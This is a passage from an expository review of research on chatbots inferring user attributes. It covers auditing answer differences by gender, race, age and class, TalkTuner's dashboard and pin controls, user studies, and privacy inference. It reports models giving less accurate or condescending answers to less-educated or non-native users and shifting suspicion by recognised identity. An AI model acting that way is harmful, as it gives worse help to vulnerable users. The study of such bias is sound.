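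Pinning an attribute shifts the chatbot's answer but doesn't correct a record of who the user is. The words of her earlier messages remain in the conversation and can still affect the answer. The vector comes from invented users, so a woman who pins "female" moves the answer towards the way language models portray women. With a fixed N, the addition is the same size whether the dashboard had her at 10% or 95% female, so pinning a reading that was already right can exaggerate it.

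She also can't pin "none". If she wants advice that ignores her gender, switching from male to female replaces one assumption with another, and a control that deletes the attribute would suit her better. But Yan and colleagues warn that removing the age direction may also remove recommendations suitable for a child, and they regard their method as a diagnostic tool that isn't ready for use in a product.

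## Auditing how inferred attributes change a chatbot's answers

Most people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose activations outsiders can neither read nor change. Outsiders can still audit these chatbots by sending the same request several times, varying a hint about the user, and checking whether the answers differ. This measures the advice that different users would get, but it can't show what the chatbot inferred about them.

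### Comparing answers to the same request

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries. She writes a set of requests that each specify a job, a city and the applicant's experience, and sends each one twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. For each request, she subtracts one suggested salary from the other. Comparing answers to different requests would work badly, because a surgeon's salary differs from a cashier's by far more than a name is likely to change either one.

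Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so identical prompts can produce different answers. The auditor therefore repeats every version and averages the results. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, describe a test for whether the remaining difference is more than chance. If the name has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. They randomly flip the signs many times and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Suppose the woman's figure is lower for all six of the auditor's requests. There are 64 ways to assign six signs, and only two (all negative and all positive) give an average that far from zero. The probability is 2/64, or about 3%, below the usual 5% threshold. Comparing several groups makes false positives more likely, so in that case Jin and colleagues divide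 the threshold by the number of comparisons.

Auditors compare written answers by scoring their similarity from 0 to 1, since they can't subtract them as they would numbers. When the same questions were asked in American and British vocabulary, GPT-4's answers had an average similarity of 0.85. Two answers to an identically worded question might also score about 0.85, so auditors need to measure that similarity too to interpret the result.

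### Names, biographies and stated identities

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large audit that OpenAI ran on its own chatbots. It defines first-person fairness as fairness towards the person using the chatbot, whereas research on algorithmic fairness had concentrated on people whom a system judges, such as applicants whose résumés it screens. The study covered six OpenAI models, 66 tasks, two genders and four races, and drew on real chats, which outside auditors rarely have. A language model compared the answers and looked for harmful stereotypes, and human raters' judgements corroborated its ratings.

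In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed short user biographies before factual questions. Because the questions had correct answers, the audit could show that some users got worse answers rather than just different ones. According to a summary by Neplenbroek and colleagues, models gave fewer factual answers when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also reported condescending answers, some of which mocked the user's way of speaking. They did not measure the effect on actual users, few of whom begin by giving a chatbot their biography.

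Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) clarified how much the choice of cue matters by comparing six cues on the same requests in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They gave seven models a name, a stated identity or an earlier chat. The name and the stated identity appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the conversation. The earlier chats came either from real people or from language models playing users. They tested ten user profiles, each defined by one age group, gender or race, on 1,666 questions and collected about 10.5 million answers.

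The questions were grouped into eight tasks, and with three attributes this gave 24 possible comparisons for each type of cue. Stating an identity in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of the 24, real chat histories in 9, and a name in the system prompt in only 1. At the researchers' 1% threshold, 24 tests would produce at least one false positive about a fifth of the time, so that single result is little evidence that the names mattered.

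Older users got salary advice up to $5,000 higher and more encouragement to see a doctor, but only when the prompt stated their age. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a stated identity as a sign that the user wants it taken into account. An audit that relies on prompts such as "I am a woman" may therefore overstate how much answers change for the many women who never mention their gender.

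The result for real chat histories should also be read with caution, because each profile had only five conversations and the researchers did not control their content. If two of one group's five conversations happened to be about money, the models might give that group different salary advice because of the topic rather than its age or race.

Changing the cue can reverse the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts about health, pay and legal problems to Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and GPT-5.2. They signalled race through first names, dialect, chat histories and explicit labels, and gender through the same cues except dialect. For both attributes, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which group fared better in eight of the nine combinations of model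 and task, with 95% intervals that did not overlap.

An audit that used a single cue would have given a different direction for the difference than most cues did in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, so these figures measure disagreement between cues, not how often an audit is wrong. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that real users produce and reporting the result for each, because a pooled average could hide effects in opposite directions.

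### What else changes with the cue

A cue may fail to convey the attribute. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to classify the user in each prompt as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often two of them answered "Black" when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user. The ranges for names cover three name lists.

| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
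| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Chat history | below 2% | below 2% |

If a chatbot gives the same answer to a user named "Tyrone" and a user with a typical white man's name, it may be treating Black and white users alike, or it may not have connected the name with race. Asking it to classify the user's race helps to distinguish these explanations, although its answer to a direct question can differ from what it infers during ordinary use.

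Conversely, a cue can change the answer without conveying the attribute. To test dialect, Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5 nano rewrite the requests in African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the results. OLMo-2 never classified the writers of these requests as Black, yet its answers changed more than those of the other two models. Depending on the task, its outcomes were between 8% lower and 8% higher than for standard English. The rewritten sentences also differed in grammar and reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task.

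Someone who speaks this dialect gets the changed advice whether or not the model has guessed her race. She may care less about the cause than the result, but the cause matters a lot to a dashboard's designer, because the dashboard could still show her race as "unknown" while the advice changed.

Chat histories introduce the largest confound, which is what the user talked about. Neplenbroek and colleagues, whose probes on real conversations scored much lower than TalkTuner's, also used those conversations for an audit. They added 50 questions in each of five areas (salary, medical, legal, political and government benefits) to conversations from PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B.

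Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the largest gap averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, at most about two of the 50 answers changed. But salary advice differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. Mentioning luxuries raised the recommended salary, and mentioning a tight budget or a job search lowered it. A statistical model that included the topic, the user's demographics and many language features explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice on the Community Alignment Dataset, and topics were the strongest predictors.

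PRISM shows how much remains unexplained. The table gives the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users.

| | Same demographic group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Two users who share a topic and a group still get figures almost $1,500 apart. A different topic adds between $170 and $200 to that gap, and a different group adds at most $25. PRISM sorts conversations into only 22 broad topics, so part of the initial gap may come from narrower differences in subject. The rest presumably comes from wording, length and other details that a dashboard wouldn't show.

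### Which answers to compare

*Reading Between the Prompts* shows that an auditor who only asks a chatbot about its user can miss much of what it infers. The paper's 14,000 scripted conversations covered 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or class. In some of them, the user never stated an identity but asked about food, drinks, hobbies or personality traits that stereotypes link to one group. When the user then asked a question such as "What is my race?", the three open models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers.

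Indirect questions gave a different result for some groups. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, the user asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", so the model had to pick a culture or stay vague. It wrote about a festival with Korean street food and K-pop. The conversation influenced that choice, but the user's culture might have had no effect on a question about tax.

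Even when users had stated their gender, Gemma mentioned the wrong one more often in its answers to indirect questions if they then discussed things associated with another gender. The increase was between 8 and 26 percentage points compared with neutral conversations. Probes on the same conversations showed larger effects, but the researchers had trained them on explicit introductions, and such probes can do badly on more natural text.

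Auditors often restrict answers to "yes", "no" or a number, which makes them easy to compare but leaves out tone, explanations and warnings. A chatbot could give everyone the same correct answer but condescend to some of them. Weeber and colleagues included one free-text task, in which models helped write about political issues. They found few differences between groups, but one small task isn't enough to establish whether free-text answers generally vary less with who is asking.

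They also asked the models to judge personal conflicts from Reddit, where users had voted on who was at fault. Adding any cue lowered agreement with the voters by up to seven percentage points. An audit should therefore include a version with no cue and, if possible, one with an irrelevant addition of the same length. Otherwise, the auditor can mistake the effect of extra text for an effect of identity.

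The studies by Neplenbroek, Weeber, Tonneau and their colleagues all drew questions from the same benchmark, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Tonneau and colleagues note that they accessed GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's interface for programmers. The consumer app may answer differently because it can add its own instructions and filters.

### An informal test of three frontier models

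A small, informal experiment from August 2026, run by one person, compared what GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 inferred about users with the advice they gave those users. The write-up rarely gives the number of runs, and the experiment was small, so its results are best treated as examples.

The models readily used stereotypes in fiction. When asked to invent a story around a name, they gave José an income of about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users with the same names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both. Requests signed Emily and Michael also got the same advice, although the models tailored it when a user wrote "I am a woman".

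In the most detailed test, two users implied their class over several turns. One talked about Aspen and boarding school, and the other about double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Both then asked the same salary question, and the experimenter waited until afterwards to ask what the user earned.

| | Gemini's estimate of current income | Gemini's salary advice |
|---|---|---|
| Aspen and boarding school | $800,000–1 million | $147,500 |
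| Double shifts and heating trouble | $85,000 | $145,000 |

The income estimates differed by a factor of about ten, but the advice differed by less than 2%. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT declined to estimate an income but named Aspen and boarding school as clues. In small open models, by contrast, steering towards a higher class had raised salary recommendations by 141%.

The author guesses that later training has left the stereotypes in place but restricted when models act on them. That would fit the results, but the models may instead have answered from the job alone and estimated the user's income only when asked. The $85,000 estimate is surprisingly high for someone who struggles to heat an apartment, and may partly reflect the salary question that came just before.

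The medical test has too few answers to rule out a problem. In 40 responses about chest symptoms, no model told a user that the symptoms were probably nothing. If the responses were split equally among six names, each name had about seven. A chatbot that dismissed the symptoms of users with one of those names a fifth of the time would still have roughly a 20% chance of never doing so in seven answers.

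Requests about taste gave different results. Users who opened with "hii", a smiling emoji and exclamation marks tended to get romance and romantic comedies, while users who asked for a book in plain words tended to get science fiction and thrillers. Travel suggestions emphasised safety and wellness for feminine-seeming users, and adventure, surfing and nightlife for masculine-seeming users.

When the experimenter asked about the cheerful user, the model said that she was probably a woman and sometimes mentioned the emojis. But emojis also signal a light mood, and a person in a light mood may want a light book. A better test would vary style and stated gender separately. With invented numbers for the share of romance novels among the suggestions, it might look like this:

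| | Plain request | Request with emojis |
|---|---|---|
| User says he is a man | 10% | 35% |
| User says she is a woman | 15% | 40% |

Here the emojis add 25 percentage points and gender adds 5. Since the model has already been told the user's gender, most of the emoji effect must have another source, such as mood or apparent age. If the emojis had no effect once gender was stated, inferred gender would be the more likely explanation for the original result. The test is imperfect because Gemma's answers in *Reading Between the Prompts* sometimes followed a stereotype instead of the user's stated gender.

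### When the chatbot recognises the person

Some audits find effects unrelated to demographic groups. Zhong and colleagues, whose study of Claude Code found that the model rarely mentions the user in its reasoning, tested 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The invented people serve as a control, showing how much of an effect comes from the employer alone.

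With well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said, and it marked other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The changes were smaller with the invented colleagues but in the same direction, so recognising the employer probably explains part of the effect.

Differences between individuals were larger. On borderline requests, Claude responded with suspicion to Amanda Askell 7.3 percentage points less often than to ordinary users, and to the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often. These two results stand out among those for 280 people, so chance may have exaggerated them. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the confidence test with Askell's identity on 24 models, confidence was lower than with ordinary users in 22 of them, significantly so in 16. In a full run on another model, GLM-5.2, different people's identities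 had the largest effects.

These findings show that an audit with invented names can miss behaviour that depends on recognising a real person. Reading the model's reasoning would seldom reveal such behaviour either. The findings do not show how chatbots treat women, older people or the poor.

### Tailoring and discrimination

An audit can show that a chatbot gives two people different answers, but not whether it should. Jin and colleagues open with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling of "color" suggests that the user means the brown ball, whereas a British user probably means the black and white one. Few people would object to a chatbot using this clue.

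They propose three questions for less obvious cases, each from a school of moral philosophy. A consequentialist asks whether the tailored answer does more good than the general one, for whom, and over what period. A deontologist asks whether using the attribute for this purpose breaks a rule, such as a privacy or anti-discrimination law. A contractualist asks whether people would accept the practice after discussing it, and whether users know about it and have consented.

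Jin and colleagues apply the questions to three cases. They treat adapting answers to American or British users as desirable, and writing worse essays for people who use African American English or make typical learners' mistakes as harmful. The third case is mixed, because agreeing on other matters with a user who professes one false belief may please her but spreads misinformation. GPT-4 answered about 89% of factual questions correctly for users who had stated a true belief, and its accuracy was seven percentage points lower for users who had stated a false one.

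Their essay results are less reassuring than they conclude. They had seven models write essays on 518 topics, given in three varieties of English, and scored the essays with an automated marker. By their own threshold, six of the seven models, including GPT-4, show at least one significant difference between varieties, but they report a disparity only for Alpaca, an early open model. The main table and the appendix also give opposite signs for the comparisons with standard English, so it is unclear which users got the better essays.

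Some tailoring is desirable. Weeber and colleagues note that extreme tiredness and nausea can be symptoms of a heart attack in many women, so advice that ignored gender could be dangerous. A child and a nurse need different explanations of a disease. Even an untailored answer may not be neutral, because it may suit whatever user the model assumes by default.

The first objection to tailoring answers to inferred attributes is that the inferences are often wrong. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, to infer seven attributes from PRISM conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Even a correct guess identifies only the user's group, so a woman who wants an adventurous holiday gains nothing from suggestions based on the average woman's preferences. She also can't see the suggestions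 a man would have got, so she doesn't know there is anything to complain about. *Reading Between the Prompts* concludes that tailoring can benefit users but should not rest on stereotypes alone.

Salary advice is one of the clearer cases. Tonneau and colleagues state the job, place, education and experience in their requests, so they count any remaining difference by race or gender as bias. When a woman asks what salary she should request, a lower opening figure would help keep her pay low, even if it is realistic because employers pay women less.

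Medical advice is a harder case because the right answer can depend on an attribute such as the user's sex or age. When it does, the chatbot could ask, which adds one message and avoids a wrong guess. Asking before every book recommendation would be tiresome, and a wrong guess there does little harm. But if the same assumption shaped hundreds of book and travel suggestions, it could still narrow what the user sees.

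Differences caused by what users talk about are the hardest to classify. The models give lower salary advice to people who discuss job searches, and younger people do so more often, so their advice is slightly lower on average. On one view this isn't age discrimination, since the model need not have inferred anyone's age and an older job seeker would get the same reduction. On another it is, because one group ends up with worse advice for no good reason. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics worked only for political questions. A chatbot that never estimated age would still give job seekers the lower figure.

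## Designing the display and testing it with users

An auditor can compare the answers that a man and a woman get, but a user normally sees only her own. A dashboard can show her what the chatbot may have inferred about her, and a control lets her see how the chatbot might answer someone else. Chen and colleagues wanted TalkTuner's screen to do both without distracting users or making them uncomfortable. They called it a design probe, a working prototype meant to draw out reactions and suggestions. They didn't expect it to be perfect, and compared it to early car fuel gauges, which swung wildly as the car moved but still showed drivers whether they had any fuel.

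A dashboard user knows her own age, but she can't check whether the chatbot assumed the age shown on the screen, so she may not notice when the dashboard's design misleads her.

### Which attributes to show

Chen and colleagues chose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status because these attributes are culturally central and influence decisions about college admissions, hiring, loans and insurance. Hidden bias in those decisions could do a lot of harm, which is a good reason to display the attributes, but people can also be sensitive about them.

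A short list of attributes can also suggest the wrong explanation for an answer. If a woman gets a disappointing salary figure while the panel shows "female", she may blame her gender, though the chatbot may have lowered it because she mentioned a job search. Weaver reports that participants in a 2025 workshop on the dashboard had similar worries. They said that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that interfaces can obscure a complex system by simplifying it.

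A designer could instead show what users want rather than who they are. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues built a cost slider that runs from "budget" to "luxury" (*Steerable Chatbots*, 2025). It can change restaurant suggestions much as a class control would, but users don't have to declare themselves lower-class, which one TalkTuner participant thought might be uncomfortable for people with low socioeconomic status. However, a cost slider wouldn't reveal whether an assumption about class had also shortened the chatbot's explanations.

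### Top guess, percentages and "unknown"

TalkTuner shows only the top category for each attribute by default, and users can open a menu to see the rest. This keeps the panel short but hides close scores. If the class scores are 91% for upper, 64% for middle and 12% for lower, the user sees only "upper, 91%". The full list would show that the conversation also resembled middle-class ones, though the user might wonder why the figures don't add up to 100%. As a compromise, the dashboard could open the list automatically when the top two scores are close.

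Chen and colleagues describe the percentage as the chatbot's confidence, but Garg's results suggest that it may reflect little more than wording. "Leans female" would be a weaker claim than "female, 80%". A note on how often such readings were right for real users would be more useful, but someone would first have to measure that accuracy.

Readings can also be unstable. Three participants noticed that theirs changed often and no longer reflected information they had given at the start. Averaging over several turns would steady the display, but it would also delay showing a real change, such as when another family member takes over. A small graph of past readings would show the instability without hiding the latest value.

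Chen and colleagues take the initial "unknown" to mean that the conversation doesn't yet contain enough information, but they don't give a rule for when the dashboard should replace "unknown" with a reading or return to it. In Weaver's example, a plain greeting changes the age reading, which suggests that TalkTuner guesses from very little evidence.

A designer could require a minimum score before showing anything. With invented numbers for 100 readings, the trade-off might look like this:

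| Minimum score | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| 70% | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| 90% | 35 | 3 | 62 |

A high minimum confidence avoids most wrong guesses but leaves much of the panel blank. A user who sees "unknown" might also think the chatbot is treating her neutrally, when it may be answering her as it would its default user. "No clear reading" would be a safer label.

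### Pinning and regenerating

When a user moves the pointer over a confidence bar, two arrows appear. The right arrow sets the category to 100% and the left to 0%, and the chatbot can then answer again. The labels "Pinned" and "Answer Changed" show the user what she has done, and she can switch the pin off. Five participants preferred using the arrows to writing a more detailed prompt. One said she felt strongly about not having to type all her information repeatedly.

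When a user pins a category, its bar changes from showing a measurement to showing the user's setting of 100%. Separate marks for the setting and the measurement would avoid confusion. Setting a category to 0% is also ambiguous, since "Upper: 0%" could mean lower or middle class.

A regenerated answer can mislead too, because it may differ from the original even when the user changes nothing. The display could therefore show three answers side by side: the original, one regenerated with the pin, and one regenerated without it. If the two unpinned answers differ from each other as much as they differ from the pinned one, the user has little reason to think the pin caused the change.

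### The 2024 user study

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner with 11 women and 8 men. Eight participants were aged 18 to 24, nine were 25 to 34, and two were over 35. All 19 had a college degree, including nine with doctorates, and 16 were students or researchers. All had used chatbots, and most had a background in science or technology.

Each participant used a plain chat, then a chat with the dashboard, and finally a chat with the dashboard and its controls. They asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a trip itinerary and an exercise plan, one task per interface. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks but don't mention randomising the interfaces, and their materials suggest the interface order given here. Participants thought aloud as they worked and answered questionnaires after the first and third interfaces. In a short final interview, they described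 what they liked, what worried them and how the dashboard had affected their trust.

Participants answered the questionnaires on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). On average, they rated their wish to see the user model in future at 6.11 (standard deviation 1.49) and their wish to use the controls at 6.00 (standard deviation 1.05). They were also significantly more willing to use the dashboard again than the plain chat.

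The table shows how many participants expressed each reaction.

| Reaction | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Found the dashboard enjoyable and wanted to use it in future | 11 |
| Linked their trust to the accuracy of the readings | 10 |
| Found it engaging to see the user model | 9 |
| Were surprised that a user model existed and was accurate | 8 |
| Felt that the chatbot had become more transparent | 7 |
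| Worried about privacy | 7 |
| Said that seeing the user model can be uncomfortable, especially if it is wrong | 6 |
| Described seeing the chatbot's inferences about them as uncomfortable | 5 |

The interviewers asked directly about trust and privacy but not about discomfort, so some participants may have felt uncomfortable without mentioning it. Three of the participants with privacy concerns worried about targeted advertising.

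Some of the users' discomfort came from being analysed by a machine at all, and some came from its mistakes. One woman said she was a little offended by "how it feels to not be understood". A man imagined someone whose friends tease him for being feminine, and who then sees the chatbot classify him as female. Yet the woman who felt misunderstood said that if a user model was always there, she would rather see and adjust it than have it stay invisible.

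### How often the readings were right

Chen and colleagues compared the dashboard's readings with participants' stated age, gender and education, but not their socioeconomic status. Average accuracy was 78% after six turns. Across all turns, it was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

The 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because a panel that ignored the conversation could have done better. Suppose it always showed "adult", "college or more" and "female". It would have been right about the education of all 19 participants and the gender of 11. It would also have been right about the age of at least 17, since TalkTuner's adult category runs from 18 to 64. The average is

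(19 + 11 + 17) / (3 × 19) = 47 / 57 ≈ 82%

Testing whether the readings adapt to the user requires a more varied group, including teenagers, pensioners and people who left school early.

The six-turn figure also comes from only part of the group. Just six of the women had conversations longer than four turns, and the dashboard misclassified three of them. One asked for camping ideas and another wrote that she didn't own any dresses, and the dashboard showed both as men with some schooling. It changed the third to "male" after she said she enjoyed outdoor activities. The probes were trained on role-played women, which may be why they misclassified women who didn't fit the stereotype. Chen and colleagues caution that the gap between men and women may not be statistically significant in such a small sample.

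### What participants found, and how it affected their trust

Nearly half the participants used the controls to identify biased answers. One man had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, but when he moved the socioeconomic status setting towards "low", the chatbot planned only eight days. The researchers had not expected this kind of bias. Another participant got a much shorter answer after changing the education or status setting. Three got more detailed answers with gender pinned to male, and one of them asked why the chatbot hadn't recommended hiking when she had said she was a girl.

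Pinning can exaggerate a difference or create one, so these examples don't establish how the chatbot treats people when nobody steers it. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with answers regenerated without a pin, so the shorter holiday could have been an ordinary mistake. Three people are less likely to have seen the same effect of gender by chance, but nobody counted how many others tried the setting and saw no difference.

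Trust tended to rise when the dashboard's readings were right. One participant said the chatbot then seemed to have a correct opinion of what she was looking for. But discovering bias often reduced trust. A woman who got better answers after pinning her gender as "male" felt the chatbot might be keeping information from her, and she was sad that the best settings didn't match her profile. Some participants' trust didn't change, either because the attributes weren't relevant to their task or because they weren't sure the chatbot had a user model.

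An accurate reading on the dashboard is a poor reason to trust the chatbot's answer, because a chatbot can correctly infer that a user is a woman and still recommend a hotel that doesn't exist. It can also be a mistake to lose trust over a biased answer given while an attribute is pinned, if the steering caused the bias.

A wrong reading can still help users understand the chatbot's answers. The man who later asked about the Maldives hadn't indicated his gender when the chatbot began suggesting dresses. The dashboard showed "female", which was wrong but could explain the suggestions, though his words might have affected the reading and the suggestions separately. Chen and colleagues saw several such matches between readings and answers, but they don't report how often the two disagreed. The man would have welcomed stereotypically male suggestions, so removing all tailoring wouldn't have suited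 him either.

### Novelty, order and attention

Testing a design with nineteen well-educated people can reveal problems, but it can't show how common they are. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing prototypes with a broader public.

The higher ratings for the dashboard are also hard to interpret. If everyone used the plain chat first, the comparison includes the effects of practice and novelty. A participant who enjoys changing her inferred age for an hour might ignore the panel after a week. Because there was no questionnaire after the second interface, the ratings can't separate the effect of seeing the readings from the effect of controlling them.

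Thinking aloud helped the researchers understand what participants noticed, but it probably also made participants notice more. Someone at home trying to book a holiday has no reason to comment on each change in the panel.

The study didn't test whether the dashboard helped anyone make a better decision. One questionnaire item asked participants whether the suggestions had improved after they used the controls, but the answers were opinions, and participants could have preferred an itinerary with worse hotels or impossible connections.

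### Later user studies

A randomised experiment from MIT suggests that people can like such a display without measurably benefiting from it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Of these, 42 saw a circular chart of how empathetic, honest or flattering the chatbot was likely to be, as calculated from its activations. The other 38 saw no chart. The chart showed the chatbot's traits rather than the user's, but the experiment still tested whether a readout of activations helps an ordinary person.

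Users of the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again 6.05, close to the ratings for TalkTuner. Yet the experiment's two groups revised their instructions about equally often, ended up with similar chatbots, and were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. With around 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed effects of up to about half a standard deviation, but high ratings alone don't show that a display changes what people do.

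The people with the chart trusted their chatbot more at the end (5.60 against 5.13). This is weak evidence that the chart increased trust, because the rise in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups. Any extra trust may also not be justified, since the chart's score for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, was only weakly related to the level the researchers requested in test instructions.

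Bo and colleagues tested three interfaces for steering a chatbot's activations to match a user's preferences. Fourteen participants rated their preferences, such as budget or luxury, and then tried each interface and a plain chat in random order. One interface had a slider, another set the steering from sample answers that the user compared beforehand, and the third adjusted it automatically during the conversation. The correlation between the stated preferences and the chatbot's answers was 0.46 with the slider, 0.59 with the sample answers and 0.26 with automatic adjustment, compared with 0.11 for the plain chat.

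But participants did not report significantly greater satisfaction or control with any of the steering interfaces. The correlations pool many answers from only 14 people, so they are rough. Still, a study that relied only on ratings could have missed a real improvement. Participants also disagreed about automatic adjustment. Some liked not having to choose, others wanted to edit what the chatbot had learned, and one felt judged when it inferred a preference she hadn't intended.

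*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) studied reactions to personal inferences in more detail. A language model used 18 people's ChatGPT histories to generate statements about their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals, and the participants rated 215 of these statements. The statements came from a separate analysis of the text, so the study provides evidence about people's reactions but not about ChatGPT's activations.

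Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were more curious than distressed, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one statement, a far larger share than the 5 of 19 in the TalkTuner interviews. The difference is probably partly because the researchers asked about each statement separately and deliberately included sensitive ones.

Participants' comfort with a statement depended on how surprising it was as well as on its content. Comfort averaged 3.17 for statements they found intrusive but expected, and 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. A dashboard could reduce surprise by showing which messages led to a reading. Participants used this kind of evidence to decide whether a statement was a misunderstanding or had no basis. In one case, someone had pasted a job description into the chat, and the system treated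 it as a fact about that person. To find the evidence behind a probe's reading, a designer could delete words one at a time and highlight those that change the score most.

Some accurate statements also made people uncomfortable. Of the 215 statements, 22 were inaccurate and made people uncomfortable, and another 15 were accurate but still made people uncomfortable. Pinning may help with a wrong reading, but someone who wants to hide a correct one needs a different control, because TalkTuner's pin would keep the attribute on the screen and strengthen its influence on the answer.

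### A test with a false readout

People may trust a display that contains no information. In Springer, Hollis and Whittaker's *Dice in the Black Box*, participants wrote about their emotions while a meter appeared to rate how positive or negative the writing was. The meter responded at random, but users could still come to trust it. *User Perceptions of Intelligent Systems*, a short account of the project, reports that the meter moved as people typed, which may have made it seem responsive. In a later experiment with a working emotion detector, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), transparency made the system seem more accurate to some participants and less accurate to others.

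*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviewed an experiment in which buttons that only appeared to regulate social media content increased people's feelings of control and trust. Users' ratings of TalkTuner could therefore reflect the experience of having a panel and buttons as well as the information shown.

Researchers could test whether a dashboard informs or misleads its users by randomly assigning people to a chat with no panel, a panel of real readings, or a panel of false readings. The false readings would come from another participant's conversation at the same stage of the same task, so they would change believably but have no connection with the user. *Watching AI Think* (2026) offers a partial precedent. It varied whether the "thinking" that a chatbot displayed for five seconds before answering emphasised emotional support or expertise.

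The participants should vary in age, gender, schooling and class. If almost all of them were adults with degrees, a panel copied from another user would often be right for them too. The researchers should also choose requests for which they have already shown that an inferred attribute changes the chatbot's unsteered answer. If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, even a perfectly accurate panel can't help users predict it.

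Before each answer, participants would see two possible versions and choose the one they expected the chatbot to give. One would be the real answer and the other would be for a user with a different inferred attribute, so random guessing would be right half the time. *Beyond PII* (2025), a related survey of people in the United States, examined whether respondents could estimate which private attributes a language model would infer from innocuous text. Participants' predictions would show whether the panel helps them understand how the chatbot behaves as well as what it infers about them.

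Participants would also make decisions that the researchers could mark as right or wrong, such as choosing the cheapest direct flight with a travel site open beside the chat. Some of the chatbot's answers would contain errors linked to an inferred attribute. The researchers would count how often people caught these errors and how often they rejected correct answers, since a panel that made people doubt everything would also lead them to catch more errors. A bonus for good decisions would give people a reason to check the chatbot's answers.

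The results could be read as follows, with each panel compared with no panel:

| Real readings | False readings | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Better predictions and decisions | No improvement | The readings inform users |
| More trust, but no better decisions | Similar rise in trust | The panel acts as a placebo |
| Better decisions | Worse decisions | Users rely on the readings, so errors can harm them |

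The study would need more people than the earlier ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

A study with three groups needs about 75 people per group, or 225 in all, to detect a difference of 0.46, the size of the trust effect that Karny and colleagues reported. Detecting a difference of 0.3 takes about 175 per group. Testing the dashboard's controls as well would require additional groups with a sham pin that regenerates the answer without steering it.

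Participants would work without an experimenter beside them and without thinking aloud, ideally over several weeks so that the novelty wears off. The tasks should avoid real medical and financial decisions, and the researchers would have to reveal the deception at the end.

Some people with the real panel will also see wrong readings of themselves. If they still predict the chatbot's answers better than people with no panel, then even a wrong reading can help a user understand how the chatbot is treating her.

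## Protecting the people whose attributes are inferred

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help with a letter to her landlord and doesn't mention her age or income. A language model may infer both from the letter. The company behind the chatbot may store the letter, or something a model inferred from it, and use either to pick an advertisement. If the chat has a dashboard, "lower class, 91%" also appears on her screen, where her flatmate can read it. The dashboard's builder can control much of what the screen shows, but has much less control over what the model infers or what the company keeps.

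### What a model can infer from text

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran an early test of such inference on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They asked nine language models to guess eight attributes. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct and the right answer among its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. It scored 98% for sex, 86% for location, 78% for age, 68% for education and 62.5% for income, though only 40 profiles had a usable income label. In an example from the paper, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

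GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy applies to facts that an attentive reader could already find, so it doesn't mean that the model could profile most Reddit users. Staab and colleagues took comments from forums likely to reveal personal facts and labeled the profiles by reading them. Eight attributes for 520 people would give 4,160 labels, but they were sure enough of only 1,066, about a quarter. They estimate that GPT-4 did the same work as human readers for a hundredth of the money and in less than a hundredth of the time.

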